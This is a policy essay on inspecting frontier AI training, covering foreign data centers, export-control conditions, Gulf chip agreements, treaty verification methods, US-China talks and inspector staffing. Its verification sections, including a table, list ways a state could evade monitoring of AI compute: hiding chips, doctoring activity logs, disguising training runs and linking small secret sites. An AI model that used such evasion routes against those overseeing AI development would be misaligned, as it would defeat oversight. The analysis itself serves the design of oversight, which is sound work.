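An AI law that copied the definitions in these laws could leave gaps. DORA exempts suppliers that serve only companies in their own corporate group. With the same exemption, an AI law could miss the machines that Meta runs for its own researchers, and a developer that rents from outsiders could avoid oversight by buying its data centers. The Bank of England's definition of a third-party arrangement would be a better starting point because it includes services from a parent company to its subsidiaries. Even that definition requires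 two separate companies, so an AI law would also have to cover a developer that owns and runs its machines without any contract.

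## Who may inspect a data center in another country?

If Congress gave an AI regulator the right to enter data centers, its inspectors could enter Oracle's halls at Abilene, but not a hall that Oracle ran in Abu Dhabi. This limit comes from an old rule of international law, which the Permanent Court of International Justice stated in the Lotus case in 1927. Turkey had prosecuted the officer on watch aboard the French steamer Lotus after it collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926. The court ruled that Turkey could do so, because states have wide freedom to apply their laws to events outside their borders. But it also held that, unless a specific rule permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State".

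American law can regulate what OpenAI does in Abu Dhabi, but American officials need the consent of the host state, the country where the data center stands, before they search the building or make a technician answer questions. The owner's permission may not be enough. Switzerland, for example, makes it a crime to carry out official acts there for a foreign state without authorization, so even a private auditor working for a foreign regulator could be prosecuted.

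### Where the data centers are

Most of the largest sites are in the United States, including all the main sites of the five leading developers except OpenAI's campus in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the US had about 75 percent of the computing power in a global dataset and China about 15 percent. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips.

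Most countries have no data centers specialized for AI. Researchers at the University of Oxford counted 32 countries that had them in 2025, which leaves about 160 members of the United Nations without any. A government with no such data center on its territory can't send its own inspectors to one or cut off its power, even if its citizens use the resulting models every day.

More AI computing may move abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes long waits for grid connections in parts of the US, local opposition, and state bills to stop new construction. Some other countries offer cheap energy, quick permits and subsidies. Running a model near its users gets them answers sooner, but a developer can train one almost anywhere with enough power and chips.

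### Orders to the company at home

The country where a developer or compute provider has its headquarters can order it to hand over records without sending anyone abroad. Until 2018, it was unclear whether American warrants covered data on foreign servers. In 2013, prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft could retrieve the emails from the US, so no American official needed to enter the building in Ireland, but the company refused to hand them over and an appeals court sided with it. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act, which requires cloud companies to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it.

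The CLOUD Act mainly serves criminal investigations, and an AI regulator could not use it for routine supervision. A new AI law could apply the same principle to chip inventories, billing records and job logs. The location of the machines hardly matters for inspecting a developer's own records. OpenAI's engineers can direct a run in Abu Dhabi from San Francisco, and evaluators stationed with them under California's proposed ASSURE Act could read the run's logs there.

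Such an order covers only what the company has or can obtain. Oracle should have a list of its chips, but if a local company owns the building, that company may hold the entry logs and camera footage. The host country's law may also forbid Oracle from sending some records abroad. An American court would then have to weigh the two countries' interests.

The home state also has no independent way to check the records. Its officials could have the serial numbers of 100,000 chips but be unable to inspect the 300 needed for a random check. They could order the company to send photographs or hire an auditor, but both methods rely on people the company chooses, and the host state could still refuse to admit the auditor.

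### Conditions on the chips

The US has more leverage before the chips leave the factory, because its export controls cover nearly all advanced AI chips, including many made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, can require a foreign data center to accept inspections as a condition of getting chips.

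The clearest example is the validated end-user program for data centers, which BIS set up in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). An approved site can receive specified chips without a separate license for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the agencies assessing an application consider whether the site will accept on-site checks by American officials. But the company's agreement does not bind the host state. According to WTTL's *Data Center Validated End User Program*, the applicant's national government must also approach the Commerce and State Departments with assurances about how the site will use and protect the technology.

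A committee from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce Departments must vote unanimously to approve a data center, but BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* allows a majority to withdraw that approval.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added conditions that came close to a full inspection scheme. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, an approved company had to:

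- report the number and types of its advanced chips at each site twice a year, including chips it had lost, moved or resold;
- keep records for five years and cooperate with audits of both records and facilities;
- have an accredited outside assessor confirm every year that the site met strict federal security standards;
- vet everyone who could enter the data center without an escort;
- keep controlled model weights on devices that no other organization used.

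Some conditions also limited what the chips could compute. Without special permission, a company could not train the most advanced closed models outside a short list of allied countries, which did not include the UAE. It could fine-tune such a model elsewhere if the fine-tuning took no more than 25 percent of the operations used in the original training. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit would have been 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector enforcing this limit would have needed the developer's job records as well as the chip count.

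The rule also restricted any connection fast enough to copy the weights within six months. The company could use such a connection only for a narrow, carefully reviewed purpose, such as sending users' questions to the model. For one terabyte of weights, that speed is about half a megabit per second, slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

It is unclear whether these detailed conditions still apply. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but the conditions were still in the printed regulations in August 2026. In November 2026, BIS repealed most of the rule, including the control category for model weights on which the training limit depended. The basic program is older than the Diffusion Rule, so the repeal may not have ended it or its on-site reviews.

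BIS can also check how a foreign company is using American technology under an ordinary license. It posts a few export control officers abroad, including in Dubai, who visit companies. The host government has to consent, but since October 2022, if it blocks a visit for 60 days, BIS can add the company to its Unverified List, which makes American exports to the company harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move to add it to the much stricter Entity List. In December 2022, BIS removed 25 Chinese entities from the Unverified List after completing checks with the cooperation of China's Ministry of Commerce.

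### The rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an American chip could rent one in another country. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this gap.

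BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a site starts serving such a customer after it has the chips, its owner or operator may need a license. Sites that served these customers before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or risk losing access to future chips. The rule makes an exception for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

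"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To get this figure for one chip, BIS multiplies its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for about 16,000 units:

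12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

The threshold of 750 H100s is far below what a frontier training run needs, because at 40 percent utilization that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A customer can't avoid the threshold by dividing its chips among buildings in a "linked" network, because the rule counts those chips together.

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. These reports could help an AI regulator learn which American companies have chips at sites whose users are not publicly known, such as the one in Johor Bahru.

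BIS leaves most of the checking to companies, which must investigate who ultimately owns or controls their customers. It also threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on governments that tolerate evasion. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that Singapore was reviewing the measure.

The rule does very little to help oversee American developers. An OpenAI training run in Malaysia would not count as supplying a Chinese company, however dangerous the model. Export controls also give the US less leverage once the chips are installed, although it can still refuse to send more, which matters to an operator that wants the next generation.

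### Agreements with the Gulf states

Governments can agree on access directly, and the UAE has gone further than most in offering assurances to get American chips. In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. American officials had worried about G42's ties to China, and it had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The two companies signed an assurance agreement on security and responsible use, worked out with both governments. Microsoft's Brad Smith, who joined G42's board, told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises.

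Microsoft's agreement with G42 lets Microsoft enforce security commitments without relying on a court in Abu Dhabi, but it is much less useful to an AI regulator. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether American officials may visit G42's sites, how soon they may visit, or what they may see. Microsoft also decides whether to bring a claim against G42, in which it has invested $1.5 billion.

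The governments became more directly involved in May 2025, when President Trump announced plans for very large AI campuses in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to those of the US and to prevent the diversion of American technology. G42, OpenAI, Oracle and other companies announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt campus that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements.

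These commitments mostly concern who gets the chips and whether China can reach them. A reviewer who found every chip in its rack and no prohibited customers would have little reason to ask which model OpenAI was training. Still, the agreements could make AI oversight easier to introduce, because the governments have already accepted that the US has a continuing interest in what happens to the machines after delivery. An added clause could set a deadline for visits, specify what inspectors may bring, and protect their notes from seizure.

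### An older example: customs officers in foreign ports

The US has stationed officials abroad before, with the host countries' consent. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it feared that terrorists could hide a weapon in a shipping container and that inspectors at an American port might find it too late. Under the Container Security Initiative, which began in 2002, it posted customs officers in ports such as Rotterdam and Singapore. The program later grew to about 60 ports, which handle more than 80 percent of the container cargo bound for the US.

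The American officers have limited powers. They use shipping data to pick out suspicious containers and ask the host state's customs officers to scan or open them. The local officers inspect the containers, usually with the Americans watching. If the local officers refuse, the US can tell the shipping company not to load the container, or the US can inspect it on arrival. Under the same arrangement, Canada and Japan have posted officers in American ports.

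The early results were mixed. In *Container Security* (2005), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that staffing problems had left 35 percent of US-bound shipments from the participating ports unscreened. Host officials had not inspected 28 percent of the containers that the Americans referred to them, sometimes because there was no time before the ship left. The auditors also questioned whether all the officers needed to be abroad, since much of their work was studying data. The customs agency later moved a lot of that work back to the US.

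A data center program could copy this division of labor. Officials at home would study the inventory and telemetry, and a small team abroad would ask the host's inspectors to open a particular rack and would watch them do it. The US would have a weaker fallback than it has with containers, because it can turn away a suspicious container at its own border, but a training run abroad doesn't have to enter the US. If the host refused to open the rack, the US would have to put pressure on the developer or withhold future chips.

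### Access to a market

A government can also regulate a developer that wants to sell in its country. The EU's AI Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based or train their models. Developers based outside the EU usually have to appoint a representative in the EU.

Article 91 of the act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the developer. These can include the amount of computing used in training, so the Commission could ask OpenAI how many FLOP came from a campus in Abu Dhabi. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating serious risks across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. The act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin fining these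 developers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit for a developer with sales of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion.

The Commission can examine a model through a network connection without sending inspectors into another country. But the EU's AI Act gives it no right to enter the data centers where these models are trained, even inside the EU, so it has to rely largely on developers' own figures for how much computing they used. The EU's financial overseers do have a right to enter data centers, but they can use it abroad only if the host country doesn't object.

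As a last resort, the Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. That would be expensive for the developer, but the machines in Abu Dhabi could keep running. The threat is weaker for a model that the developer keeps for its own research. It is also weaker when it comes from a smaller market. OpenAI would hesitate to leave the EU, but a small country that made the same demands might lose access to the model.

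### What could go wrong at a foreign site

Foreign sites pose security problems that better inspection rights would not solve. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. The strikes cut the power and set off fire suppression systems, whose water did further damage. Iran's state media said the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

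Brookings points out that no agreement with a host state can guarantee the physical safety of the machines. Stronger buildings and air defenses help, but they are expensive and may not stop a long campaign of cheap drone attacks. Resident inspectors would share the danger, and their government might evacuate them in a crisis, which would leave no American official watching the site when theft or sabotage was easiest.

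The host state can be a risk. Its laws may let it compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates, and even close allies have intelligence services with their own interests. If American developers came to depend on Gulf campuses, the host governments could also use that dependence in a diplomatic dispute, since moving a large campus would take years. A host that can threaten to shut down a major training site can more easily refuse an inspection.

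Brookings argues that the risks of foreign sites depend on the work, the operator and the country, and it plans further papers to compare them. It does not conclude that foreign sites are unacceptable. Google's charity, Google.org, helps fund the project, and Google has an interest in where governments let companies build data centers. Brookings's argument suggests that a government could set different oversight terms for different work. It might allow a Gulf site to run a finished model with few conditions, but require agreed inspection rights before a developer sends the site the weights of an unreleased model.

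### A Gulf campus with three companies

In a simplified version of Stargate UAE, G42 owns the campus, Oracle runs the machines, and OpenAI rents them to train a model that it sells in Europe.

The UAE has the strongest claim to enter, because the campus is on its territory. It is responsible for fire safety, the power supply and the people who live nearby, and it can pass a law letting its own inspectors examine the machines. It could reasonably object if American officials knew more than its own about what happens in an Emirati building. But the UAE is not a neutral inspector. Its national security adviser chairs the company that owns the site, and Gulf governments have invested state money in AI infrastructure. An Emirati inspector who found something wrong would be reporting a problem at one of the country's most prestigious projects.

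American officials could enter if the UAE agreed, most likely as part of the terms for the chips. The contracts would also have to require G42's guards to admit them and Oracle's technicians to open the racks. Joint visits may be the easiest for the UAE to accept, as they were for many ports. The UAE might ask for something in return, such as a copy of the findings or visits to a site in Texas. The US would probably resist visits to Texas, and doing so would make it harder for the US to insist on a permanent post in Abu Dhabi. European officials would have no right to enter.

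Demanding logs is much easier. With a suitable law, the US could get job records from OpenAI and chip-hour records from Oracle without sending anyone abroad. The European Commission could question OpenAI about the model. The UAE could demand records from G42 and from Oracle's local staff, and might try to obtain the weights the same way, although confidential computing would make that harder.

Several parties could stop the run. OpenAI's engineers could end it from San Francisco, and Oracle could disable the jobs or the network. An American court with the legal authority could therefore order either company to act. The UAE could send someone to cut the power, whether or not the US agreed. Canceling the chip licenses would be too slow for an emergency, and a European sales ban would not stop the run.

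The difficult case is when the remote commands fail, because somebody on the campus then has to switch off the machines, and the US can't order an Emirati guard to let its official through. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on who may ask for a shutdown, who cuts the power, and who enters the hall to confirm that the machines have stopped.

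## Where would inspectors under an international AI agreement go?

At the Abu Dhabi campus, the US would be checking on a partner that wants American chips. Under a treaty with China, American inspectors would work in a country whose government might be trying to deceive them, and Chinese inspectors in Texas would face the same risk.

An international agreement changes what inspectors need to find out. A domestic regulator wants to know whether OpenAI manages its risks well, and it can punish a company that lies. A rival state mainly wants to know whether the other side is training bigger models than the treaty allows, and it cannot punish the other side's companies. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade inspection. Such a state could forge a developer's meeting minutes or order the developer's engineers to lie.

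*Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, gives the usual reasons for basing verification on computing power: frontier training needs huge amounts of it, the equipment is physical and measurable, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. A treaty could instead limit what models are able to do. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that they would have preferred this, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

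Their draft treaty shows how strict a limit on computing could be. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work toward AI far more capable than humans. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10²². It also bans any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the largest unmonitored group would reach the ban after

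10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years. It could complete a run that needed approval in 18 days, so the limit works much better against big violations than small ones.

### Ten ways to check

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sorted ten methods by the access they require.

| Method | Access needed | How a state might evade it |
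|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | None | Build underground, release heat into a lake |
| Whistleblowers | None | Keep the project small and secret |
| Energy monitoring | None | Put the data center inside a power plant |
| Customs data | None | Make chips at home or use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | None | Buy through shell companies |
| Data center inspections | The inspected state's permission | Hide hardware, doctor the logs |
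| Chip factory inspections | The inspected state's permission | Hide production lines |
| Developer inspections | The inspected state's permission | Hide code, or use an organization not registered as a developer |
| Chip location tracking | Rules for chip makers | Alter the chip, fake its location |
| Automatic reports from chips | Rules for chip makers | Alter the chip's built-in software |

Only three of these methods involve visits by inspectors. At a data center, inspectors would compare the chips with the declared inventory, calculate the site's total computing speed, look for tampering and read the chips' activity logs. At a chip factory, they could count the lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, to estimate the factory's maximum output. At a developer, they would review code, check that the company had carried out its safety tests, and ask key staff about their concerns.

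Inspectors could come on a schedule, arrive at short notice when another state was suspicious, or stay permanently. Nuclear treaties have included both visits and permanent monitoring. New START, between the US and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and the earlier START I allowed continuous monitoring of certain facilities.

Wasil and colleagues suggest showing inspectors enough to rule out a forbidden training run, but not exactly what the machines are doing. This may be difficult at a data center. They expect inspectors there could detect forbidden training only if the chips kept an activity log, and a state could doctor the logs. Visiting the developer would give inspectors other evidence, if they knew about the developer the state was using.

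### Counting chips and accounting for their time

Scher and Thiergart describe a procedure that inspectors could start using without new technology and carry out without seeing any code. Each country declares where its AI chips are and how many each site has. Inspectors check a random sample, and a register records every later sale or move. Since a chip could disappear between visits, inspectors may also need cameras and control of the site's exits. New chips enter the register at the factory, which is practical because fewer than 20 plants make them.

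Inspectors who know where the chips are still don't know what the chips compute. A data center operator would therefore have to account for enough of the chips' time that the remaining chip-hours could not add up to a forbidden run. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the operator would have to account for about 68 percent of that total. With the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the share would rise to 99.7 percent, because leaving 1 percent unaccounted for would allow a run three times the limit.

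Sensors that distinguish training from inference would help, but Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could probably disguise its training if it accepted a slowdown of, say, 20 percent. Their stronger checks need the developer's cooperation. For example, inspectors could read a permitted job's code while recording its normal power draw. The developer could also declare a job in enough detail for inspectors to rerun part of it and compare the results. Inspectors would do the rerun on computers that both sides trusted not to leak the code, and would ideally learn only whether the declaration was true.

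Creating such computers could take years of joint work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centers, which the parties would build and guard together.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than every large data center. Most data centers have no AI chips, and some run classified government networks. Searching for undeclared sites is also unreliable, because a state could link 20 small sites for one large run. Each would have 5,000 H100s and draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data center construction, and they think focusing on data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where large secret sites are less of a concern.

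### Approval before training

Inspectors could also check a training run before it starts. In a reporting model that the UN Scientific Advisory Board calls promising, a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large run, and the compute provider verifies the notification before granting access to the chips. This needs no foreign inspector in the building, but it resembles a customer check and, like other such checks, does little when the provider and the developer are the same company. It also gives a rival country little assurance if the provider's own government is behind the violation.

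The board mentions that meters added to existing sites could remotely report power use and network traffic and detect tampering. The meters would not show what a computation was for. Chips with built-in verification could show more, but expert estimates of the effort range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to the view that it can't be done.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency that would harmonize and monitor national regulation, like the International Atomic Energy Agency for nuclear material. The national regimes would rely on reports of how data centers use their chips. To check these reports, an auditor could send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answered too slowly might be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work,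 but might have to visit the site to make sure nobody had tampered with the chips.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies much more on people at the site. Before any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could start, American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility would both have to approve it in writing. The country would have to report all the training code and data, and estimate how much computing the run would use. Staff of the treaty's technical body could read this material under supervision, either at the facility or through another secure method, and a log would record what they opened. Inspectors would check that the code used only approved techniques, and they could not take data or storage devices away.

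These inspectors would work at the data center, but they would do much of the work that California's ASSURE Act would give to evaluators at the developer. They would still need the developer to supply the code and data, and probably to explain them.

### Inspectors inside developers

A limit on computing becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in four years, only just enough to need approval under their treaty, so they also want to restrict research into better training methods.

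Counting chips is a poor way to enforce a restriction on AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100 chips. Researchers often need larger experiments to find out which ideas work at scale, but a lot of the early work would fit on a single server.

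Scher's list of 28 possible measures includes placing full-time auditors inside selected developers, with the NRC's resident inspectors as the precedent. The auditors would come from the treaty's inspectorate and check that the company was not doing forbidden research. Inspectors could also interview researchers, oversee monitoring software on work computers, and require at least five employees from different divisions to sign statements that no such research was under way. A cheaper alternative is to require the company to keep records and hand them over on request. Scher thinks companies would accept this more easily but that the evidence would be weaker.

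Scher considers automated review a better method for known developers than resident auditors, and the best one overall. An AI system would read all the code and experiment logs and report only possible violations. Inspectors would have to make sure that the system read everything and that nobody had manipulated it. Scher also expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, possibly all of it. An auditor in the developer's offices would then have fewer people to question, and more of the research would take place as inference in a data center.

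People may still be the most useful source of evidence in the short term. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with a treaty. Three use chips, network devices or sensors, which a determined state could probably get around until much more research is done. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, which need relatively little preparation. How well interviews work depends on whether the people interviewed can lie convincingly.

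### Secret sites and trade secrets

A government might refuse to admit foreign inspectors to a data center that also does secret work. Tracking the location of AI chips reduces this problem because a classified site without them can stay closed to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart also recommend keeping AI data centers out of sensitive military facilities. That advice is less useful if the armed forces want to run AI models on their own classified machines, since a rival would most want to see those chips.

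The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with secret sites by letting member states demand a short-notice inspection of any facility, and the host may not refuse. According to Scher, no state has ever used this right, so it is not good evidence that a nuclear power would open a secret data center. Scher suggests that an international judge accepted by the host country could approve each search.

Inspectors could also steal what they see. The draft treaty's ban on removing storage devices would help protect a model's weights, which are too large to memorize. It would do much less to protect training methods, which Scher notes are often small pieces of knowledge that an inspector could remember after reading the code. Automated review would reduce this risk by giving inspectors a finding instead of the code. Repeating the work in a neutral data center would also reduce it. Confidential computing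 could let inspectors run an agreed test on a model without seeing its weights, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it would withstand every state's attacks.

Protecting trade secrets this way gives the inspectors less evidence. If an inspector sees only the answer "compliant", the inspector's government has to trust the software that produced it, and would probably want its own experts to examine that software first.

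### Too many sites, and sites nobody declared

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready to use but lists the labor it requires as its main limitation. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Stationing one American and one Chinese resident inspector at each of the larger sites would take 670 to 2,650 people, not counting cover for leave or night shifts.

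Most of those sites need no resident inspector if they have no AI chips. Countries could also move their chips to fewer places, as the draft treaty would require for any group larger than 16 H100s. Companies could still own the chips and use them remotely. Concentrating the chips would reduce the number of inspectors needed, but it would be expensive for the companies, and an attacker would need to hit fewer targets.

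Inspectors cannot visit a site they do not know about, and Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focused more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones. In the one study they rely on, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container and has ordinary-looking cooling equipment.

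These results apply to data centers that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At the usual speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. They would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which would give whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more time to find the site.

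Sales records provide another check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect further tracing to leave around a million unaccounted for. A treaty that tracked all new chips would stop this hidden stock from growing, and the old chips would gradually become less competitive.

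Inspectors at a developer might also find clues about a hidden site that even a perfect count of the chips at a declared data center would not reveal. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can advance frontier AI. A secret project would probably need some of them, and an auditor who knew a company's staff might notice that several leading researchers had stopped coming to work.

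### The talks between the US and China

The US and China had no inspection agreement in early December 2026. Axios reported that they had agreed after a September summit to start a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. Neither statement indicates whether either side would accept foreign inspectors.

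On December 6, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the US should pause AI development only as part of a global pause that included China. He called the chance of China joining "very low", "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that the pause would also have to be verifiable. Verification would require some way to check for hidden training in both countries. Amodei has a commercial interest in this position, because it would let Anthropic keep developing models until China agreed.

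Beijing responded to Amodei's proposal for a global AI pause within two days, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). Its reaction to an earlier essay of his shows how difficult negotiations could be. In that essay, published in September, Amodei wanted the AI industry to slow down, but also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. The foreign ministry dismissed his warning about a Chinese lead as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

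The dispute over chip sales would complicate even a simple chip count. An honest Chinese declaration could reveal chips smuggled in despite American export controls, and the sites that used them. China would have little reason to provide one unless the US first promised not to use it to enforce those controls.

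## How could the work be divided between data centers and developers?

On July 21, 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced two bills, one about AI developers and one about data centers. Together they would give the government figures on how much electricity each large site uses and access to finished models, but neither would require a company to report what it is training.

### Senator Warner's two bills

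The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, or S.5061, would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before releasing it. The bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, so staying below a FLOP threshold would not exempt a developer. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the developer would not need the government's approval to release the model and would not have to fix the problems the NSA found. The White House already set up a voluntary version of this testing by executive order in June.

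A developer could still train a model and use it internally for months without telling the NSA, because the duty applies only before a release. The fine for withholding access would be at least $100,000 a day. A year of minimum fines would total $36.5 million, less than Anthropic pays SpaceX for one day of computing.

The *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S.5054) would apply to data centers that draw 25 megawatts or more. Operators would have to report each site's monthly water and electricity use, peak power demand, backup power, and the rules on how far it must be from neighboring property. They would not have to report how many chips a site has, who its tenants are, or what kind of work is done there.

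The electricity figures could be of some use to an AI regulator. A 25-megawatt site can run about 20,000 H100s, which would need four to five months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The bill would therefore cover any single site that could do such a run much faster with similar chips. But the report due each December 31 covers the previous calendar year, so January's figures could arrive 23 months later. A more useful provision would let officials request the figures directly from the electric utility, even if the utility had signed a confidentiality agreement with the operator.

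King & Spalding considered the bills unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ends. Other proposals in Congress also focus on developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft law in June that would require leading developers to undergo two independent audits a year, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They have since turned part of that draft into a separate bill that would require audits and transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

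### Four designs

A law for overseeing training could station residents at developers, at data centers or at both. It could also combine residents at developers with automatic reports from compute providers. The table compares these designs, with staff numbers for an example of six developers and 96 data centers.

| Design | What overseers see | Who answers for a failure | Staff | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
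| Residents at developers only | Data, code, tests, logs and decisions, but the machines only through the developer's records | The developer | 90 to 120 | Good, because the developer can retrieve its own records from home |
| Residents at data centers only | Chips, cables, power and guards, but little about the purpose of the work | The compute provider, but only for the site and its records | 192 | Poor, because each host state has to consent |
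| Residents at developers, automatic reports from compute providers | The developer's records, plus each provider's chip-hours and network traffic | The developer for the model and the total computing, the provider for its own figures | 120 to 150 | Fairly good, if foreign providers agree to report |
| Residents at both, under one regulator | The developer's records and the physical site | The developer for the model, the provider for the site | 282 to 312 | Good for the developer's records, poor for the sites |

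Residents at developers could track the machines through company records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing, which would show a resident how many chips each project received. But if the developer left a whole data center campus out of those records, the resident would have no second list to compare them with.

Residents at data centers would have that second list, but nobody on site could explain it. This design also leaves a gap in responsibility. If a model trained at Abilene proved dangerous because of a badly designed reward, Oracle could truthfully say that it had supplied working machines and guarded the building. The regulator would have had nobody who could have questioned OpenAI about the reward beforehand.

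Each large compute provider's systems would automatically send the regulator a daily file listing its customers, the chips and hours each one used, and the traffic between sites. This goes further than the suggestion by Heim and colleagues that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. A false file could look just like a true one, so the regulator would still need to make surprise visits and count chips.

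Resident inspectors at both the data center and the developer could work together quickly. If an inspector at Abilene saw technicians lay a new cable between two halls on Monday, a colleague at OpenAI could ask on Tuesday what it was for. But more people would have access to the halls and to confidential records, and any of them could leak or steal something. If a foreign state refused to admit residents to its data centers, the regulator would have only the residents at the developer.

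### How many people would it take?

The 96 data centers in the example are the sites that Epoch AI tracked on November 18, 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Stationing two residents at each, as at a small nuclear plant, would take 192 people. Of the 96 sites, 76 were operating and 20 were under construction, so a regulator that waited for sites to open would start with 152 residents.

Bank supervision offers a comparison for staffing at developers. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of that size at six developers (the five in the earlier table and one newcomer) would total 90 to 120 people. The design with automatic reports adds 30 analysts, about as many people as the European authorities have overseeing 19 technology suppliers.

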